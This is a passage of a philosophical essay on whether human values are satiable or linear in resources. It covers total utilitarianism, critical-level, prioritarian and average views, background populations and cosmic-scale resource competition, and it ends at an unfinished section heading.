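# Aggregative ethics and the competition between satiable and insatiable human values

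## What does it mean for a value to be satiable or linear in resources?

Aggregative ethical views rank outcomes by combining the good and the bad in all lives, most simply by adding them up. The best known is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting everyone who ever lives. Philosophers mostly discuss such views as guides to conduct, but the people who hold them also compete with people who want other things. If humanity's descendants keep settling new territory and accumulating wealth for millions of years, far more resources will end up going toward some aims than others. Which aims receive more will depend partly on how much reason their holders have to want more.

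*Resources* here are the matter, energy, space and time that an agent can use. A *value* is anything by which someone ranks outcomes, whether a private want, like a comfortable old age, or a moral ideal, like a world without suffering. *Human-like values* are the values people hold now, plus any they would develop from these through changes they endorse.

### From resources to value

Comparing values requires a common scale. MacAskill (2025) uses gambles to build one in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse for *Better Futures*, a series on the long-term future. Human extinction with no morally valuable successor counts as 0. The best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, counts as 1. To place another future on the scale, one finds the gamble between these two outcomes that is exactly as good. If a guarantee of that future is as good as a 30%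 chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. This works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and that obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Some reasonable views do neither, and MacAskill mostly leaves them aside.

Using this scale, we can plot the most value an agent could achieve with each amount of resources, R. The shape of this curve matters a great deal.

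On a *linear value*, twice the resources, well used, achieve about twice the good. The hundredth galaxy adds as much as the first. On a logarithmic value each doubling of resources adds the same amount, so progress becomes very slow but never stops. Both are insatiable, and linear values are the main kind. (A value could in principle rise faster than resources do, but MacAskill finds such views very implausible.)

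A *bounded view* holds that the value of an outcome can never exceed some fixed amount. A *satiable value* can be met almost in full with a small part of the available resources, so adding more makes almost no difference. A simple formula for the fraction of the value met by resources R is R/(R + k), where k is the amount needed to meet half of it. Resources of 9k meet 90% of the value, and 99k meet 99%.

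A ceiling is not enough to make a value satiable, though. If k is vastly larger than any amount of resources an agent could ever obtain, R/(R + k) is almost exactly R/k, so the bounded value behaves in practice like a linear one. Whether a bounded value is satiable in practice depends on how close the available resources can bring it to its ceiling.

*Curvature* is how fast the worth of extra resources falls as an agent gets more. Economists often express it as the percentage by which the worth of one more unit drops when holdings rise by 1%. It is 0 for a linear value and 1 for a logarithmic one, and for R/(R + k) it approaches 2 as holdings become much larger than k. Attitudes to risk also reflect curvature. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observe in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance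 of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Someone who valued power linearly would be indifferent between the two.

### Wants that end and wants that do not

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that humanity might by then have solved its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. He based the prediction on a division of needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have. Keynes thought people might satisfy these fairly soon, in the sense that they would then prefer to turn their energies to non-economic purposes. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes wrote that these "may indeed be insatiable",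 because they rise with the general level.

Relative needs, such as the desire to be richer than one's neighbours, can make people compete, but they are insatiable in a different way from linear values. If everyone's resources double, a person with this desire is no closer to satisfying it, whereas a total utilitarian can do twice as much good.

Keynes also distinguished the love of money as a possession from the love of money as a means to enjoying life, and the same distinction applies to resources in general. Nearly everyone with an aim has some use for resources as a means. A woman who wants only a quiet village life for her descendants may still want defences, reserves and a margin against accidents. Her demand can be large if the dangers are large, but it stops growing once the village is safe enough. A total utilitarian also wants resources purely as a means, but their demand keeps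 growing because there is always more wellbeing to bring about. So a want for resources purely as a means can be either satiable or insatiable. The nearest thing to wanting resources for their own sake is an *expansion-only value*, whose holders want only to spread as fast as possible.

In a passage from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) quoted by Huseby (2017), the moral philosopher Joseph Raz called a principle satiable if "the demands the principles impose can be perfectly met". People can always satisfy an insatiable principle to a higher degree. Raz's test is looser than the definition above in that it doesn't limit the quantity of resources. Someone could perfectly meet the goal of filling every reachable planet with life, but doing so would take all available resources.

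According to Edward's *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* (2022), Raz counted the principle that one should make people happy as satiable and the principle that one should maximise pleasure as insatiable, and he criticised utilitarians for reading the first as the second. He also claimed that all the foundational ideals of morality and politics are satiable. If that were right, total utilitarianism would be a misreading of a satiable ideal. But Raz offered little support for such a broad claim, since by his own account he could only work through one popular candidate.

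Raz held that if a lifeguard can save either three drowning people or two, but not all five, there is reason to save all five, and saving three comes closer to full compliance. Edward objects that anyone who accepts an impossible demand of this kind can no longer consistently rule out insatiable ones. This inference seems too quick, because the demand to save all five would be fully met if all five were saved, even though the lifeguard cannot do it, whereas a demand to maximise has no point at which it is fully met.

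### The satiability argument

If human values are mostly satiable, then past some modest level of wealth, more resources would do almost nothing for what people care about. People at that level would have little reason to keep saving, take large risks or race anyone for territory. Anyone whose values are not satiable would still have reason to do all three. Keynes expected a similar division after the end of scarcity. He thought many people with "intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" would go on pursuing wealth, and everyone else would merely stop applauding them.

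Over long periods such a difference can compound. Keynes estimated that the £40,000 Queen Elizabeth invested from her share of Drake's 1580 plunder would, at 3¼% compound interest, have grown to about £4 billion by the time he wrote, as much as all of Britain's foreign investments. By the same logic, people with satiable values would eventually own only a small share of all resources. The satiability argument is that they may have little to regret, because a small share is all they need.

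Bostrom and colleagues give the fullest support for the last step. They consider an economy enormously enlarged by machines far more intelligent than people, and call values "resource-satiable" if that economy could satisfy them almost completely at very little cost. One example is giving everyone a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, excellent healthcare and other goods for 5% of world output. For the 2018 population, that would require an output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings.

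Another example is a planner who cares mostly about shoppers who want meat and very slightly about animals. While the economy is small, she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the economy is extremely rich, any concern for animals is enough to make her end factory farming. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for a willingness to give weakly supported values the small consideration they are due, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They conclude that in a very rich world, the amount of altruism matters less than whether there is any.

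They limit the argument to values that meet no direct opposition and lose out to stronger ones only because resources are scarce. A wish that nobody anywhere should keep animals in misery takes few resources to grant, but no amount of wealth will reconcile it with a neighbour determined to keep them that way. The argument also assumes that whoever holds the rest of the universe will leave the small share alone.

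An important objection to the premise that human values are satiable is that some people are total utilitarians. Their value does not saturate, because resources that can do no more for existing people can support additional ones. To them, a small share of the universe is close to a total loss, so they always have reason to compete for more. Keynes saw that it would stay reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. He seems to have had poorer contemporaries in mind, whose need does come to an end, but the need has no end if "others" includes everyone who could ever live.

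People with linear values have a reason to compete for resources, but they may not win. One obstacle is *pure time preference*, the rate at which an agent cares less about a benefit merely because it comes later. A person with a linear value and a high rate of time preference would rather use resources soon than let them grow, and may lose ground to someone more patient. They may also have to compete with holders of an expansion-only value, who spend nothing on anyone's welfare.

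### One galaxy out of twenty billion

Physics limits the resources that values can compete for. Space is expanding and carries distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation starting from Earth could only ever reach part of the universe. MacAskill estimates that this part, the *accessible universe*, contains 20 billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are reachable, assuming that self-replicating probes can travel at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that the observable universe holds no other civilisation.

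Suppose a civilisation holds only the Milky Way and uses it as well as possible. For simplicity, assume every galaxy has 100 billion star systems. The civilisation's people have a satiable value, R/(R + k), where R is resources and k is one star system. This is a generous k, since the "common-sense utopia" MacAskill describes, with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, fits inside the solar system. They also have a linear value, R divided by total resources.

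| Resources held | Satiable value, R/(R + k) | Linear value, R/total |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 0.5 | 1 in 2 × 10^21 |
| 99 star systems | 0.99 | about 1 in 2 × 10^19 |
| The Milky Way | 0.99999999999 | 1 in 20 billion |
| Half the accessible universe | just under 1 | 0.5 |
| All of it | just under 1 | 1 |

Judging by the satiable value alone, these people should refuse to stake the Milky Way on a chance of winning the whole accessible universe if the risk of losing everything were greater than about one in a hundred billion, but judging by the linear value alone, they should accept the bet if the chance of winning were greater than one in 20 billion.

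A logarithmic value gives a result in between, because each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Starting from a single star system, it takes about 37 doublings to reach the resources of the Milky Way and about 34 more to reach those of the whole reachable universe, so a civilisation that has the Milky Way is already a little over halfway. A value can therefore be insatiable without making one galaxy negligible.

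The exact fraction is uncertain. MacAskill also arrives at one 20-billionth, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise go to extremely good ends. Based on the star counts of Bostrom and colleagues, the Milky Way's share would be higher, between one billionth and one ten-millionth, though all of these fractions are close to nothing on a linear value.

A share of resources is therefore a different measure from a share of achievable value, and someone with almost none of the resources can still achieve almost all of the possible value. The reverse is also possible. MacAskill argues that the best uses of resources probably achieve far more value per unit than almost any other use, so a civilisation could use all 20 billion galaxies in some ordinary way and achieve only a small fraction of the value possible under a linear view.

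Shares of resources also have to add up to one, so a larger share for one group means a smaller share for the rest, but shares of achievable value don't have to add up to one. The Milky Way alone has room for a billion different satiable values, each with 99 star systems and each 99% met. Two rival linear values that split the accessible universe evenly each get half of their achievable value, unless a single use of resources happens to serve both.

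## Why does total utilitarianism value resources linearly?

Total utilitarianism counts only wellbeing, and extra resources add less and less to any one person's wellbeing, as a second coat helps less than the first. If total utilitarians could only enrich existing people, they would therefore face steeply diminishing returns. The view values resources linearly only if those resources can support additional people.

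### Enriching people or adding them

Let c be the resources one person uses over a lifetime, and let c0 be the amount at which a life is neutral, neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Suppose the person's wellbeing is ln(c/c0), where ln is the natural logarithm. Wellbeing is then 0 at c0, negative below it, and about 0.69 higher each time c doubles.

When N people share a stock of resources R, an equal split gives the largest total wellbeing, because an extra unit adds more to a poorer person's wellbeing than to a richer person's. Each person then gets R/N, and total wellbeing is N × ln(R/(N × c0)).

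If N is fixed, each doubling of R adds 0.69 × N to total wellbeing, however large R already is. If 100 people share a stock of 1,000 × c0 equally, each has 10 × c0 and a wellbeing of 2.3, so the total is 230. A stock a million times larger raises the total only to about 1,612, seven times as much.

If the planner can also choose N, one more person adds their own wellbeing to the total but shrinks everyone else's share by about one part in N. This lowers each other person's wellbeing by about 1/N, or about 1 across the whole group. Adding people therefore raises the total until wellbeing per person falls to 1, and lowers it after that. Wellbeing is 1 when c = e × c0, where e is about 2.718. The best plan therefore has R/(e × c0) people with a wellbeing of 1 each, so the total is also R/(e × c0). Doubling R doubles both the population and the total, while each person lives as well as before.

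Here is what different ways of dividing the same 1,000 × c0 would achieve:

| Resources per life | Wellbeing per life | Number of lives | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × c0 | 0.41 | 667 | 270 |
| 2 × c0 | 0.69 | 500 | 347 |
| 2.718 × c0 | 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 4 × c0 | 1.39 | 250 | 347 |
| 10 × c0 | 2.30 | 100 | 230 |
| 100 × c0 | 4.61 | 10 | 46 |

The same result holds without a logarithmic wellbeing function. If w(c) is the wellbeing of a life that uses c, then R supports R/c such lives, and their total wellbeing is R × w(c)/c. The planner picks the c with the highest wellbeing per unit of resources. That choice doesn't depend on R, so the total is proportional to R. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the general condition in *Optimum population size*. On a graph of wellbeing against consumption, the best c is where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve.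 She adds that this is unlikely to be more than a few times c0, so the lives the planner chooses in such models are fairly modest.

The result requires c0 to be above zero. If a life were worth living on any consumption, however small, the planner could always raise the total by dividing the stock among more people. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2024) describes this limit: as the subsistence level falls towards zero, the optimal population grows towards infinity and each person's consumption shrinks to nothing. Linearity would return if each life required some minimum amount of physical resources, since the planner could then create only so many lives from each unit.

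The model also assumes that everyone has the same wellbeing curve and that wellbeing depends only on consumption. It treats resources as "manna from heaven", in Greaves's phrase, although people produce much of what they consume. It also ignores time. Nakano and Nishimura study a dynasty whose generations live off a shared stock. In their model, if the stock earns any return and the planner gives later generations equal weight, a longer dynasty is always better and total wellbeing has no limit. Doubling the starting stock then doesn't double the total, which is infinite either way. The linear result applies to a finite quantity of resources, such as the contents of the accessible universe.

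### Separability

Total utilitarianism is *separable*, meaning each region adds to total value independently of the rest. A total utilitarian therefore doesn't need to allocate the resources of billions of galaxies centrally, which nobody could do.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define a view as separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X is better than Y exactly when X plus Z is better than Y plus Z. Anyone choosing between X and Y can then ignore Z. Total utilitarianism is separable because Z adds the same amount of wellbeing to both sides. Average utilitarianism is not, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how well everyone else is doing. They call a view *additive* if the value of a population is a sum of contributions, one per life, each of which depends only on that life's wellbeing. Every additive view is separable.

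The accessible universe can be divided into regions with similar resources, each so large that events in one hardly affect the others. On an additive view, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the regions, so the best plan for the whole is to carry out the best plan for each region. If one region can produce a value of v, a billion regions can produce a billion times v.

MacAskill also observes that at large scales only linear views are separable in resources. If two regions together are always worth the sum of what each is worth alone, then two similar regions must be worth twice as much as one. Satiable values are not separable. Under the value function R/(R + k), with k equal to one star system, the first star system adds 0.5 and the second adds only 0.17, so the worth of the second depends on whether anyone is using the first.

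People who find linearity hard to accept therefore have to deny separability somewhere, for example by valuing variety. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise the possibility of a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing. If diversity matters, the billionth copy adds much less than the first, whereas a total utilitarian would count every copy in full. A region filled with copies would also be worth less if another region already had them.

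### Related moral views

The same calculation works for any additive view, with wellbeing replaced by whatever a life contributes on that view. The maximum total value is R times the contribution per unit of resources at the c where that ratio is highest.

On a *critical-level view*, a new life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive threshold, so adding a life that is worth living but falls below the threshold makes the world worse. With a threshold of 1, each life in the model contributes ln(c/c0) − 1, and the best plan gives each person e × e × c0, about 7.4 × c0. This plan creates only 37% as many people as a total utilitarian would, each with a wellbeing of 2, but value is still proportional to R. Nakano and Nishimura give an example without growth or discounting, measuring consumption in units of the amount that brings a life exactly to the threshold. A stock of 150 units is best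 spread over about 55 generations, for a value of 55.2. By the same formula, a stock of 300 would support about 110 generations and produce twice the value.

*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Each life contributes f(w), where w is its wellbeing and f rises more and more slowly. One example is f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), which is 0 for a neutral life and never exceeds 1. In the model, a life then contributes 1 − c0/c. The best plan gives each person 2 × c0, supports R/(2 × c0) people, and has a value of R/(4 × c0). So the prioritarian creates more people than the total utilitarian and makes each of them worse off, which is a strange result for a view that gives special weight to the badly off. It happens because f reduces the value of making a good life better, so creating new lives becomes relatively more valuable. The sum has no limit, even though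 each life can contribute only a limited amount.

| View | Best resources per life | Lives created | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 2.72 × c0 | 0.37 × R/c0 | 0.37 × R/c0 |
| Critical-level view, threshold 1 | 7.39 × c0 | 0.14 × R/c0 | 0.14 × R/c0 |
| Prioritarianism, f(w) = 1 − e^(−w) | 2 × c0 | 0.50 × R/c0 | 0.25 × R/c0 |

Each view measures value in its own units, so the sizes in the last column aren't comparable across rows.

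Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, proved something close to a converse. They studied rules for choosing how many people should share a given stock equally. Under mild technical conditions, a rule is consistent with some view in this family (total, critical-level, or a version of either that is averse to inequality) if and only if the population it chooses grows in proportion to the stock. But these choices don't determine how much better one outcome is than another. Someone who valued the square root of total wellbeing would choose the same population as a total utilitarian for every stock, but would need four times the resources to achieve twice the good. The two would disagree only about gambles. So total utilitarianism is linear in the sense used here only if its holders also maximise the expected total when outcomes are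 uncertain.

*Negative utilitarians* care only about reducing suffering. There seems to be no limit to how much suffering they would want to prevent, since, as MacAskill points out, one could apparently always make a terrible future twice as bad by making it larger. But they don't want to create more lives, so if they were alone in an empty universe, they would already have the best outcome and no use for resources. Their demand for resources depends on what others would do. If other people would fill each galaxy they control with a given amount of suffering, keeping twice as many galaxies from them prevents twice as much suffering, so negative utilitarians value territory linearly. If everyone else would avoid causing suffering, or would sign and keep an agreement to avoid it, a small amount of resources might be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention suffering-focused views on which the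 only good outcome might be to leave most of the accessible cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. People with such a view would still need to control the cosmos if anyone else wanted to settle it.

On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Creating a happy person isn't better for that person, because if they had never existed, there would be no one to be worse off. These views therefore give no value to adding lives, which puts their holders in the position of the planner with a fixed N. In the logarithmic model, going from one star system to the whole accessible universe is about 71 doublings, which would raise each existing person's wellbeing by about 49. That is a large gain for those people, but a total utilitarian could use the same increase in resources to multiply total wellbeing by 2 × 10^21. If each person's wellbeing has a ceiling, the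 person-affecting value is fully satiable. The main complication is that many future people may exist whatever anyone does now, and some person-affecting views count their interests too. On those views, the amount of resources that would be useful grows in proportion to the number of people others will create.

### The most value-efficient use of resources

The linear view depends on separability as well as on having resources. If each parcel of resources contributes value independently, the best use of every parcel is whichever arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit. Unless several arrangements tie, the best possible future consists of as many copies of that arrangement as will fit. MacAskill suggests that the arrangement could be as large as a planet whose history lasts for an epoch or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief, simple experience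 of bliss.

For a hedonist, who thinks wellbeing consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, this arrangement is *hedonium*. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay for resources optimised to produce pleasure, along with *dolorium* for resources optimised to produce pain. *Utilitronium* can mean the same as hedonium, or more broadly whatever arrangement is best on a given theory of value, such as one that values satisfied preferences.

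Shulman argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. If so, the worst use of a galaxy would be about as bad as the best use is good. Simon Knutsson, who writes about the ethics of suffering, objects that this ignores the resources needed to make the hardware and its software, and that hardware optimised for pain may take fewer resources or be easier to make. Shulman also proposed distinguishing traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by how much hedonium they would require to accept a given amount of dolorium. Anyone who accepts a finite exchange rate still values resources linearly, because more hedonium always improves the outcome.

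MacAskill concludes that on a linear view a future is close to the best only if nearly all resources go to nearly the best use. The arithmetic is simple. If people put a share s of all resources to uses that are q times as good as the best one, and waste the rest, the future is worth s × q. Someone who controls 90% of the resources and uses them half as well as possible achieves 0.45. (MacAskill calls a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, and by that standard half of the resources would be enough, though only with perfect use.)

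How demanding this is depends on how much worse ordinary uses are than the best. In the model above, a planner who gives each person 10 × c0, nearly four times the ideal amount, still achieves 63% of the maximum. But MacAskill's claim is about the choice between kinds of lives and experiences. There he expects the distribution of value per unit of resources to be *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are distributed this way. He also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. And if the value of an arrangement is the product of its scores on many dimensions, a few arrangements that do well on all of them will be far better than the rest.

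This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The survey relies on people putting numbers on remembered feelings, and it doesn't measure the resources needed to produce the experiences. MacAskill adds that even someone who is uncertain whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect a fat-tailed distribution overall. That is right about the average, so the very best uses deserve a lot of attention. But someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary good lives are nearly as efficient as anything could be should also think there is a 50% chance that a universe full of such lives would be close to the best.

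People with linear values also disagree about the best use of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist could consider this future nearly perfect. Someone who thinks wellbeing also includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty could consider it a nearly total loss, and the hedonist could find a future of rich human lives just as wasteful. Both are total utilitarians, yet they have reason to compete for the same galaxies.

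### Can returns diminish after all?

Doubling the resources of a fixed population doesn't double total value, as the case with a fixed N shows. But a total utilitarian who receives twice the resources will choose to support twice as many people at the same standard of living, since that takes twice as much matter and energy. Returns aren't linear in the short run or wherever something other than resources limits the population. A total utilitarian who can't affect the number of people for the next thirty years has roughly logarithmic returns for those thirty years.

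Even with a fixed number of people, returns to resources might not diminish much if technology could extend lives indefinitely. If lifetime wellbeing were proportional to the number of happy years, doubling the resources could double a person's happy years and therefore their wellbeing. If each extra year added less than the one before, a total utilitarian would prefer creating new lives to extending existing ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on the total view, a small population of very long-lived beings would then miss out on most of the possible value.

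Another worry is that production may not scale linearly. Greaves expects average wellbeing at any one time to follow an inverted U as population grows, because a tiny society struggles to feed itself and can't support specialists such as doctors and printers, while a very large one suffers from crowding, pollution and shortages. On a single planet, doubling the population could therefore more than double total wellbeing or reduce it. MacAskill grants that returns to scale can rise or fall at familiar scales, and that specialisation and trade might bring increasing returns to a whole civilisation. But he assumes that returns become roughly constant at very large scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere.

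There is a good argument for that assumption. Crowding on one planet doesn't reduce what a second planet can do, so a civilisation can avoid diminishing returns by copying whatever works. The gains from trade between galaxies are probably limited too, because even light takes millions of years to travel between most of them. Knowledge complicates this argument, since a discovery made in one galaxy can be useful in all of them. If more resources kept leading to better ways of producing wellbeing, value could grow faster than resources. But once a civilisation had learned nearly everything useful, value would again grow in proportion to resources.

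The hardest objections for a sincere total utilitarian involve aims that go beyond the accessible universe, because these aims could have diminishing returns to resources. MacAskill gives three examples. A total utilitarian might want to maximise the probability of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the probability. They might attempt acausal trade, which means cooperating with distant civilisations they can never contact, with each side acting on its predictions of what the other would do. Or, if this world is a simulation, they might try to make a deal with whoever runs it. In the last two cases, they would start with the best trading partners and move on to worse ones.

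MacAskill leaves the three possibilities open but doubts that they would make much practical difference, because the future would still have to be optimised for something very specific and unusual. And if resources can produce infinite value, then on some ways of comparing infinite amounts, twice the resources still produce more value, so a total utilitarian would still want more resources.

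## Which other moral views are linear in a very large universe?

Total utilitarians always have a use for more resources because their view puts no upper limit on the value of an outcome. Bounded views do set a limit, but whether their holders would eventually have enough resources depends on what the limit applies to and on how much value exists beyond anyone's reach.

### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

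Suppose the value of the whole universe is v = X/(X + 1), where X is all the good in it, so v can never exceed 1. If distant civilisations that we can't affect already supply X = 1, then v is 0.5 before we do anything. Adding one millionth to X raises v by just under a quarter of a millionth. Adding two millionths raises v by just under half a millionth, which is only about one part in two million less than twice the first gain. The gains are nearly proportional to what we add because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough interval.

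The same curve is far from straight when the addition is as large as the background. Adding 1 raises v from 0.5 to 0.667, and adding 2 raises it to 0.75, so doubling the addition multiplies the gain by only 1.5.

More generally, let v = X/(X + k), with a background of B. Doubling an addition d multiplies the gain by 2(B + k + d)/(B + k + 2d), which is close to 2 whenever d is small compared with B + k. A bounded value can therefore behave linearly either because k is large or because there is a lot of value elsewhere (a large B).

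MacAskill thinks B is probably enormous. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite, so a vast number of alien civilisations very likely exist. He concludes that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which he considers the most natural kind of ceiling, makes no practical difference.

That is right about someone with no other values. But our addition is worth less the larger the background is. When B is much larger than k, a background ten times larger makes the same addition about a hundred times less valuable. Someone who also wants a comfortable life for their children would weigh this smaller gain against a want that is as strong as before. If the universe contains an infinite amount of good and no bad, v is already at its ceiling and nothing we do can change it.

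Uncertainty about the background matters even more. Let k be one star system used well, and suppose there is a 99% chance that aliens fill 10^22 star systems and a 1% chance that we are alone. Another star system adds almost nothing to v if the universe is crowded, but the first few add a great deal if we are alone. Until we hold about 10^21 star systems, most of the expected value of one more comes from the 1% chance that we are alone, in which case our values are satiable. So people who are 99% sure of a crowded universe could behave almost like people with satiable values.

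In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), a written discussion among several researchers, Michael St Jules worried that non-linear views end up endorsing egoism, or at least favouring far too strongly the beings we are most confident matter morally. The arithmetic above suggests that this happens because, if each additional being counts for less, the possibility that very few beings matter gets most of the weight, and each of us is most confident that we ourselves matter.

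### Average utilitarianism with a background population

Average utilitarians rank outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, which makes them look satiable. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add n new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers adding people once n is above about 6.7 billion, while an average utilitarian prefers raising the existing people however large n is.

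The example leaves out everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas define the *background population* as the number of lives at each level of wellbeing that will exist whatever the chooser does. It includes the dead and any aliens out of reach. Suppose it contains Z lives with an average wellbeing of c, and we add n lives with an average of w. The average over everyone then changes by

(w − c) × n/(n + Z).

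The second factor is the satiable curve R/(R + k) with n in place of R and Z in place of k. If we could create far more than Z lives, average utilitarianism is satiable. If Z is much larger than any population we could create, the change is almost exactly n(w − c)/Z. Since Z is fixed, an average utilitarian would then make the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian whose threshold is the background average c.

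Tarsney and Thomas prove this and also show how large the background population must be to reverse a choice. For example, the choice might be between adding ten people at a wellbeing of 10 and adding a thousand people at 1, with a background average of 0. The ten have the higher average on their own, but adding the thousand raises the overall average more once the background population exceeds 100.

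They prove similar results for several other views that are not additive:

| View | How it ranks outcomes | Condition on the background | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Average wellbeing | Average of c | Critical-level view with threshold c |
| Variable-value views | Average wellbeing, or a rising function of it, times a function of population size that levels off | Average of c | Critical-level view with threshold c |
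| Two-factor egalitarianism | Total or average wellbeing, minus a penalty for inequality that varies smoothly with the distribution | Fixed distribution of wellbeing | An additive view, which is prioritarian in the two cases they work out |
| Rank-discounting with a floor | A sum that gives less weight to better-off people, but never less than some positive amount | Fixed distribution, with nobody we add worse off than the worst-off in the background | Total utilitarianism |
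| Geometric rank-discounting | The same kind of sum, with weights that shrink towards zero | Fixed distribution, with lives above, below and between all the levels at stake | Absolute priority for the worse-off |

The last row is an exception, because no sum of ordinary numbers can represent absolute priority for the worse-off. Tarsney and Thomas find this view's consequences absurd. It implies that adding one excellent life, slightly worse than the best lives in the background population, can be so bad that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

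The theorems are also weaker than the word "becomes" suggests. They show that for any two populations, some background is large enough to make the rankings agree, but the required size depends on which populations we compare. For variable-value views there is no general formula for that size, because the function of population size may take arbitrarily long to level off.

### How large is the background?

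Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived on Earth since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20. Both numbers far exceed the present human population, but competition over the accessible universe depends on how they compare with the population it could support. Tarsney and Thomas quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that it could support at least 10^32 human lives of a century each.

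If the background population were only Earth's past vertebrates, an average utilitarian would achieve 99% of the possible gain with about 5 × 10^22 new lives, one two-billionth of Bostrom's figure. Earth's history therefore isn't nearly enough to make average utilitarians compete for galaxies as total utilitarians would, and they would do so only if the background also included enough aliens.

Tarsney and Thomas infer from measurements of the curvature of space that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part and 154 times as large as the accessible part. If every region the size of our accessible universe had a civilisation as populous as ours could become, we would have at least 153 counterparts, and doubling our population would multiply the gain in average wellbeing by about 1.99. This evidence concerns only the size of the universe, and Tarsney and Thomas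 take no position on whether such civilisations exist.

They also consider cases between these extremes. In their example, ten billion people are alive, and 10^17 more will live if humanity avoids a catastrophe, which has an even chance of happening. The present generation can improve those odds by lowering its own average wellbeing from 1.5 to 1. Future people would average 2, and the background population averages 0. With no background population, an average utilitarian would accept the sacrifice only if it raised the chance of survival by at least 25 percentage points. With a background of 10^13 lives, an increase of one in 8,000 is enough. With 10^20, the threshold is one in 40 million, almost exactly what a critical-level utilitarian would require. The background of 10^13 makes survival much more important, but the importance of survival is capped by the size of the background and no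 longer grows with the size of the future.

The average wellbeing of the background matters as much as its size. If most lives in the universe belong to small, short-lived animals, the average is close to zero or perhaps slightly below it, and average utilitarians would act much like total utilitarians. If most belong to advanced aliens, the average could be anything. In the logarithmic model of the last section, a critical level of 10 would require about 60,000 × c0 for each life. Value would still be proportional to resources, but a given stock of resources would produce only about 1/22,000 as much value as it would for a total utilitarian. If no life we could create would be better than the alien average, adding people could not raise the average, and an average utilitarian would have no reason to settle space.

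Average utilitarians could avoid all this by counting only the lives that their choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, and that it sets people with identical values against each other. In their example, Ann and Bob both ignore the past. Ann can create either a person with a wellbeing of 0 who dies before Bob makes his choice, or a person with a wellbeing of −1 who lives alongside the people Bob creates. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the first person, Bob will choose the single person at 6, because that gives the higher average among those he counts. If she creates the second, he will choose the three at 5, because they raise the average more. Ann therefore creates the person at −1 to influence Bob, though both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the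 three at 5.

This is a serious drawback, but someone who accepts it does get a satiable view. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the background population is large even among future lives, with perhaps 10^16 wild vertebrates over the next century. A background of that size matters for choices made today, but it is negligible beside 10^32.

### A person who can always use more

Average utilitarianism could also be linear without any background. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, MacAskill argued that it is approximately linear as long as at least one possible individual's wellbeing is. He imagined creating "Mr Utility Monster", whose wellbeing rises in proportion to his resources, and giving him all resources. If N people have ever lived, including him, each unit of resources adds a fixed amount to his wellbeing and one Nth of that amount to the average.

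Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, replied that a fixed population has diminishing returns, and MacAskill answered that indefinitely long lives might change this. Mogensen also asked why the shape of the curve should matter, since a curve with a high enough ceiling still allows futures many orders of magnitude better than ours. MacAskill granted this in principle, but said that people accept a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions that imply a very low one on a cosmic scale.

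The monster argument replaces an assumption about aliens with one about a single mind, of a kind nobody has observed. If wellbeing is logarithmic even for the best-designed person, going from one star system to the accessible universe would add only about 49 to that person's wellbeing, as in the last section. But the argument does show that average utilitarianism has no built-in ceiling. Average utilitarians would be satiable only if every possible person were satiable, or nearly so, and the background were small.

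### A ceiling on the difference we make

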